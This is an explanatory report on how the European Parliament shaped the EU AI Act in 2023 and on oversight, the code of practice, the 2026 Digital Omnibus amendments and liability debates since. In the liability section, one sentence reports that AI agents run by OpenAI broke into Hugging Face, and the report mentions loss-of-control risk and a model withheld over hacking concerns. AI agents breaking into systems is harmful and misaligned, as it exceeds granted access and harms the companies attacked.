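Article 28b would have placed the same duties on every developer of a foundation model. In October the Spanish presidency suggested stricter rules for "high-impact" models only, and by the fourth trilogue the two sides were moving towards this graduated approach, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

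France and Germany then objected, with Italy's support. The Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting to signal that they would not accept a law without rules on foundation models, and on 10 November Euractiv reported that the whole Act was at risk. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed an alternative they called "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* describes a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical information about their models, including their intended uses and the results of studies on bias. Developers would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code. The law would regulate AI systems and their uses, but not the underlying models.

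France had Mistral AI to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both of which were trying to compete with the large American developers. Bertuzzi said that one of Mistral's co-founders was a former French minister with direct access to President Macron, and called this "the most powerful lobbying you can have". The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. France was still resisting when the ambassadors discussed the matter on 1 December, although Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* found other governments more flexible.

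The resulting rules for general-purpose models have two tiers. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". If a model does pose such a risk, its provider must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattacks.

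The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations such as additions or multiplications). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and by the number of tokens (the words or word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. In December 2023 the Commission thought the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

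MEPs therefore won binding rules on models, which the three governments had opposed. In exchange, they agreed to apply the duties on risk reduction and testing only to the largest models, and to drop the duties on data governance and quality management.

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, attributes the relaxation of the rules to European start-ups. Wang compared drafts, position papers and lobbying records from June 2022 to December 2023, and found that EU lawmakers resisted the American firms but gave way after Mistral and Aleph Alpha won over their national governments. The start-ups had better access, their technical information seemed more credible, and they appealed to the EU's wish for technological independence.

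The timing fits, and so does Bertuzzi's remark that lobbying by big tech tends to unite politicians against it. But Wang overstates how much the start-ups obtained. The thesis describes the final rules as merely encouraging self-regulation for most models, when in fact all providers have binding duties. The two tiers also look more like the Spanish proposal that France and Germany opposed than like the code of conduct they wanted. The deadline may explain some of the compromise as well. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, recalled "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT appeared, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

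### High-risk systems and the impact assessment

Under the Commission's proposal, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, even if it only sorted files for a recruiter. Both the Council and the Parliament wanted to exempt harmless systems from the high-risk category. MEPs would have required a provider that thought its system posed no significant risk to notify the authorities, who would have had three months to object.

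In September the presidency proposed a compromise in which listed systems would be high-risk by default, but providers could assess for themselves whether an exception applied. According to the Council of the EU, the remaining disagreement was that the Parliament wanted to give providers more freedom in this assessment. On this account, the Parliament did not always ask for stricter rules. According to an October report by Euractiv, the Parliament's own legal service warned that such a filter would create legal uncertainty.

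In the final Act, a listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
- improves work that a human has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a document
- detects departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing human judgment
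- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. Software that ranks job applicants on their likely performance is therefore always high-risk. A provider that uses an exception must document its reasoning and register the system, but does not need an authority's prior approval. Social Europe's *The AI Act deregulation in disguise* warned that large corporations could slip through loopholes in the deal. The filter does depend on firms judging their own products honestly, though regulators can use the register to decide which systems to check.

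The idea of a fundamental rights impact assessment came from the Parliament. Before using almost any Annex III system, a deployer would have had to examine how it might affect people's rights, give outside bodies such as equality and consumer organisations six weeks to respond, and abandon the system if it could not find a way to reduce the risks. In July the presidency offered an assessment for public bodies only. By November it considered some form of assessment "absolutely necessary" for a deal, but wanted it to be "relatively light and easy to comply with".

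MEPs got the fundamental rights impact assessment extended to private firms that provide public services and to the use of AI for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to choose staff does not have to carry one out. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, who is affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. They must also send the results to the authorities. The negotiators dropped the six-week consultation and the explicit duty to abandon a system whose risks the deployer cannot reduce.

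### Who prevailed, and on what

The most thorough study of these changes is Palmiotto (2025), *The AI Act Roller Coaster*. She used process tracing, a method that reconstructs the steps leading to an outcome and checks the evidence for each. In a June 2024 draft, she concluded that the Parliament had strengthened fundamental rights safeguards in the trilogues, but that the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. She attributed this to governments' reluctance to give the EU power over matters they regard as central to the state.

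Nobody published minutes of the trilogues, but process tracing can still show when a provision changed and whose wording survived, with help from leaked documents. In January 2024 Bertuzzi published an 892-page table with the three institutions' texts and the draft agreement in parallel columns, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*. It is much harder to establish why a negotiator gave way or what they got in return. The Council's papers occasionally contain clues. The November note describes the impact assessment as closely linked to the bans and the police exceptions, which suggests that the presidency was conceding on one to gain ground on the others.

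The treatment of national security supports Palmiotto's conclusion. In 2022 the Council wanted to exclude it from the Act. By November 2023 the presidency, which negotiated for the Council, thought the Parliament would never accept that wording. The text it put forward in the final session excluded only military and defence systems outright, while reserving the governments' powers over national security. Yet the final Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, even when a private contractor runs them, so the Council regained an exclusion its negotiators had been ready to give up.

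The Council also got much of what it wanted for police and border authorities. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Normally two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but national law can waive this for police and border guards. The EU's large migration and policing databases do not have to comply with the AI Act until the end of 2030.

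Benifei credited the deal to "the European Parliament's resilience", and Tudorache said that it offered strong safeguards against abuses of technology by public authorities. A coalition of rights groups disagreed in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), criticising the weak impact assessments and the exceptions for police and migration authorities. The outcome looks better when compared with the Commission's proposal, which had fewer bans, no impact assessment and no right to an explanation, than with the text MEPs adopted in June 2023. Even compared with the proposal, Tudorache's claim about public authorities is too generous, because the final Act excludes national security and the proposal did not.

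White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* reports that all 27 governments endorsed the agreed text on 2 February 2024. The Parliament's two lead committees approved it later that month, and the plenary adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. That was 24 more votes in favour than the Parliament's own, stricter text had received nine months earlier.

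## Overseeing and revising the law since 2024

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other systems. MEPs can ask the Commission about this supervision, but they cannot order an investigation or fine a company.

### Oversight and its limits

Any MEP can question the Commission, which must answer but need not change its policy. Committees can hold hearings but cannot make a company attend. In April 2026 the internal market committee invited the AI developer Anthropic to discuss Mythos, a model the company had held back for fear that it could exploit software vulnerabilities. It also invited Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on the model's technical details.

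The gap between the two institutions widened on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the Commission has since sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An individual MEP can do little more than criticise the enforcement publicly. Uuk says Axel Voss has done so, calling it too weak, particularly on what companies do to avoid losing control of their models.

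The internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint working group to follow the Act's application. Brando Benifei chairs it with Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. The group gathers information and passes it to the committees. In February 2025, for example, Benifei told the internal market committee that he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

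The Parliament can veto delegated acts, which the Commission uses to change certain details of a law. Either the Parliament or the Council has three months to block a Commission change to the list of high-risk uses or to the computing threshold for the largest models.

Most of the Act's negotiators remained in Parliament after the June 2024 elections and could use these tools. They included Benifei, Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kosma Złotowski and Kateřina Konečná. Dragoș Tudorache, Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov left.

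The Parliament had moved to the right. By June 2026 the EPP had 184 of the 718 sitting members, according to the figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It could form a majority either with the conservative ECR, the nationalist Patriots for Europe and the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), for a total of 377 members, or with the S&D and Renew, for a total of 397. It did not have this choice when the Parliament wrote its position on the AI Act.

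### The letter on the code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office, and MEPs had no vote on it. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

In March 2025 seven MEPs wrote to Virkkunen about the third draft. All had been rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs for the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* that the minister who had negotiated the Act for the Council also signed the letter.

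The draft had two lists of systemic risks. Developers of the largest models had to assess every risk on the first list but could choose which to assess from the second, which included risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected that assessing these risks was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and that the negotiators had never intended this.

Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025), citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, reported that watering down the rules would likely mean companies no longer had to test their models for racist or discriminatory content. In a joint letter published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2025), civil society groups said a developer could also refuse to tell firms building on its model about any risk it had chosen not to assess. Fortune (2025) linked the dispute to lobbying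 by American AI companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

The Act gave the MEPs a good but not conclusive argument. Its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and racist text may not meet that requirement because small models can produce it too.

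The final code of July 2025 contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (EPRS, 2025). It partly meets the MEPs' demands. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, and deal with any that they identify. Developers can no longer ignore these other risks, but they still make the first judgment on whether their own models pose them. It is hard to say how much the MEPs' letter contributed to the change, because civil society groups were asking for the same thing.

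### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to comply with these rules, but the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

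Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, and McNamara were the Parliament's rapporteurs. Niestadt's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set out the three institutions' positions. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, compared those positions with the result.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Final law |
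|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Apply once standards are ready, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Apply on those two dates | Apply on those two dates | Apply on those two dates |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Products under sectoral safety law | No general exemption | No general exemption | AI requirements to come through the sectoral laws | Exemption for machinery; case-by-case limits for other products |
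| "Nudifier" systems | No ban | Ban, including on child sexual abuse material | Ban, unless effective safeguards prevent such images | Ban covering both, with a similar exception |

The Parliament and the Council both wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. These were the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so companies got at least as much time as the Commission had offered. The difference was probably small in practice. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the Parliament's implementation timeline.

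Parliament was stricter than the Commission and Council on marking, the machine-readable labelling of AI-generated images, sound, video and text. It secured a deadline two months earlier than the one the other two institutions wanted.

The ban on nudifiers, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In early 2026, Grok's users made millions of such images within a few days, according to Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. Both the Council and the Parliament had a ban in their positions, although A&O Shearman lists it among the provisions that first emerged in the trilogues. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system designed to produce these images, or one that foreseeably can, unless it has reasonable safeguards. Using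 a system to make them is also illegal.

Two of the Parliament's earlier gains survived in a reduced form. The Commission had wanted to drop the requirement that providers register listed systems they considered exempt from the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the Council restored the requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. Firms must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level.

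### The failed trilogue and the May deal

The rules for regulated products were the most contentious issue. Under the Parliament's position, makers of medical devices, toys, lifts and other regulated products would have followed only their own sectoral laws, and the Commission would have added AI requirements to those laws where it found gaps. MEPs asked for lighter rules on this point than the governments did, whereas in 2023 they had asked for stricter ones.

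The demand came from the EPP and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. Several governments, the centre-left in the Parliament and Merz's coalition partner, the Social Democrats, opposed it. The day before the decisive trilogue, the Social Democrats in the German parliament sent their European colleagues a letter marked "VERY URGENT!" urging them to resist. Even McNamara, who had to defend the Parliament's position, had warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

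The talks on 28 April collapsed after 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). The failure put pressure on everyone, because the high-risk rules would apply in August unless the Parliament and the Council adopted the delay first.

Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. It removed only machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act, and the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery regulation. The Commission can exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and boats from particular requirements of the Act where sectoral law already has similar ones. The deal also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk, provided its failure would not endanger anyone.

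The plenary approved the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026). The Parliament's implementation timeline gives the adoption date as 29 May, but MEPs had not voted by then.

### Why support fell

In March, 569 MEPs voted for the Parliament's position, with 45 against and 23 abstentions. In June, 423 voted for the final law, with 57 against and 174 abstentions. Support fell from 89% of those voting to 65%.

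Nearly all of the change came from right-wing groups. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), no ECR or Patriots member opposed the March text or abstained. In June, 62 of the 75 ECR members who voted abstained, as did 51 of 77 Patriots and all 22 ESN members. These three groups account for 135 of the 174 abstentions.

They thought the law did too little for business. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, the ECR Group had called the March text a "necessary but insufficient step". In June it tabled amendments to exempt research and testing before a system reaches the market (Pisonero Hernàndez, *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*). The Parliament voted first on the compromise, which passed, so it never voted on the amendments. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468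 votes to 135. Abstaining was probably easier because the trilogue had cut back the exemption for products, the most deregulatory part of the March text.

Of the 73 French MEPs who voted in June, 57 abstained, including members of Renew. Most of Renew's French members had also abstained in March. The Left mostly voted against both texts. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, The Left and the Greens argued that the Act had not needed reopening and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Both groups welcomed the nudifier ban, though, and 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted in favour.

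The lost votes did not endanger the law, because the EPP, S&D and Renew supplied 338 votes in favour, more than half of all those voting. Kokalari told the plenary that the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara said it was preserving the Act's structure.

Critics outside the Parliament also disagreed about whether the law went too far. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the exemption for machinery, whose failure can injure people, and called the mechanism for other products a back door to further deregulation. Under that mechanism, the Commission can lift a requirement only if sectoral law offers at least equivalent protection, but the Commission itself decides whether it does. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it will do so through implementing acts, which the Parliament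 cannot veto.

The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance feared that limiting the nudifier ban to "identifiable" people would create loopholes. Raposo (2026), by contrast, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she found the changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time. This is largely true of Annex III systems, which face much the same rules 16 months later than planned, but less true of machinery.

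### Liability

In 2020 the Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 would still have required victims to prove that someone was at fault. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that the fault had caused the harm.

Voss was rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive, on which MEPs suspended work until they had finished the AI Act. In early 2025 they were still divided over it. Złotowski, who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, called the directive "premature and unnecessary", according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. In February, before the Parliament had adopted a position, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.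 Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "a big reluctance by the Council".

Voss and Benifei then asked the Commission to include an updated version in its digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The Commission did not include one. A study the Parliament published in July 2025 found both the abandoned directive and the existing rules inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended strict liability, Inside Privacy reported. Strict liability was close to what MEPs had requested five years earlier.

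The revised Product Liability Directive covers some of the harm AI systems cause. It replaces the 1985 directive that MEPs had criticised in their robotics resolution, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. It treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation without proving fault if a defective AI system injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal files.

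It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it does not help someone who is refused a loan by a biased system. Businesses cannot claim under it either. In these cases victims have to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

The dispute returned to the plenary on 22 October 2026, after a summer in which AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alex Agius Saliba of the S&D called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Van Sparrentak, for the Greens, asked for a law that also covered the testing and development of AI. She said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. Kokalari replied that the two groups were living on "a completely different planet" and that the EU already had a full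 rulebook in the AI Act.

Benifei had answered this argument a few days earlier on Jahangir's podcast, where he said that the Act lets regulators fine a company but the fine does not compensate the victim. He is right, and the Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. An agent that causes damage during a test, before it goes on the market, probably falls outside that directive too.

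The EPP is not united behind Kokalari. In the same debate, Voss called for an international inspection regime with liability requirements (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Even a united Parliament would need the Commission to make a new proposal and national governments to accept it.

### Other laws and further requests

MEPs have also helped to write rules on AI into other laws. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 forbids companies to dismiss a delivery rider or driver by algorithm alone. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess the risks of their recommendation algorithms and offer users a version that does not rely on profiling. MEPs' position on a new directive, adopted in June 2025, would make it a crime to use AI systems designed for child sexual abuse. The EU has signed a convention on AI and human rights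 drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, but needed the Parliament's consent to ratify it.

The Parliament has also continued to ask for new laws. In December 2025 it used Article 225 to request rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. MEPs wanted humans to take all decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay. The Commission was already consulting employers and unions about a Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject.

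In March 2026 MEPs called for new rules to protect creative works from use in AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The call came shortly before the EU's 2019 copyright directive was due for review, from June.

On 12 November 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in democracy and public administration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. MEPs asked for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, as reported in The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The committee that prepared the text had taken nuclear non-proliferation as its model.

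The resolution also proposed an AI observatory within the Parliament, which would help committees assess how AI laws are working. The Parliament could largely arrange this itself, unlike a treaty or a new EU law. But MEPs want it to be "budget-neutral", according to *MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so any staff would have to come from existing services.
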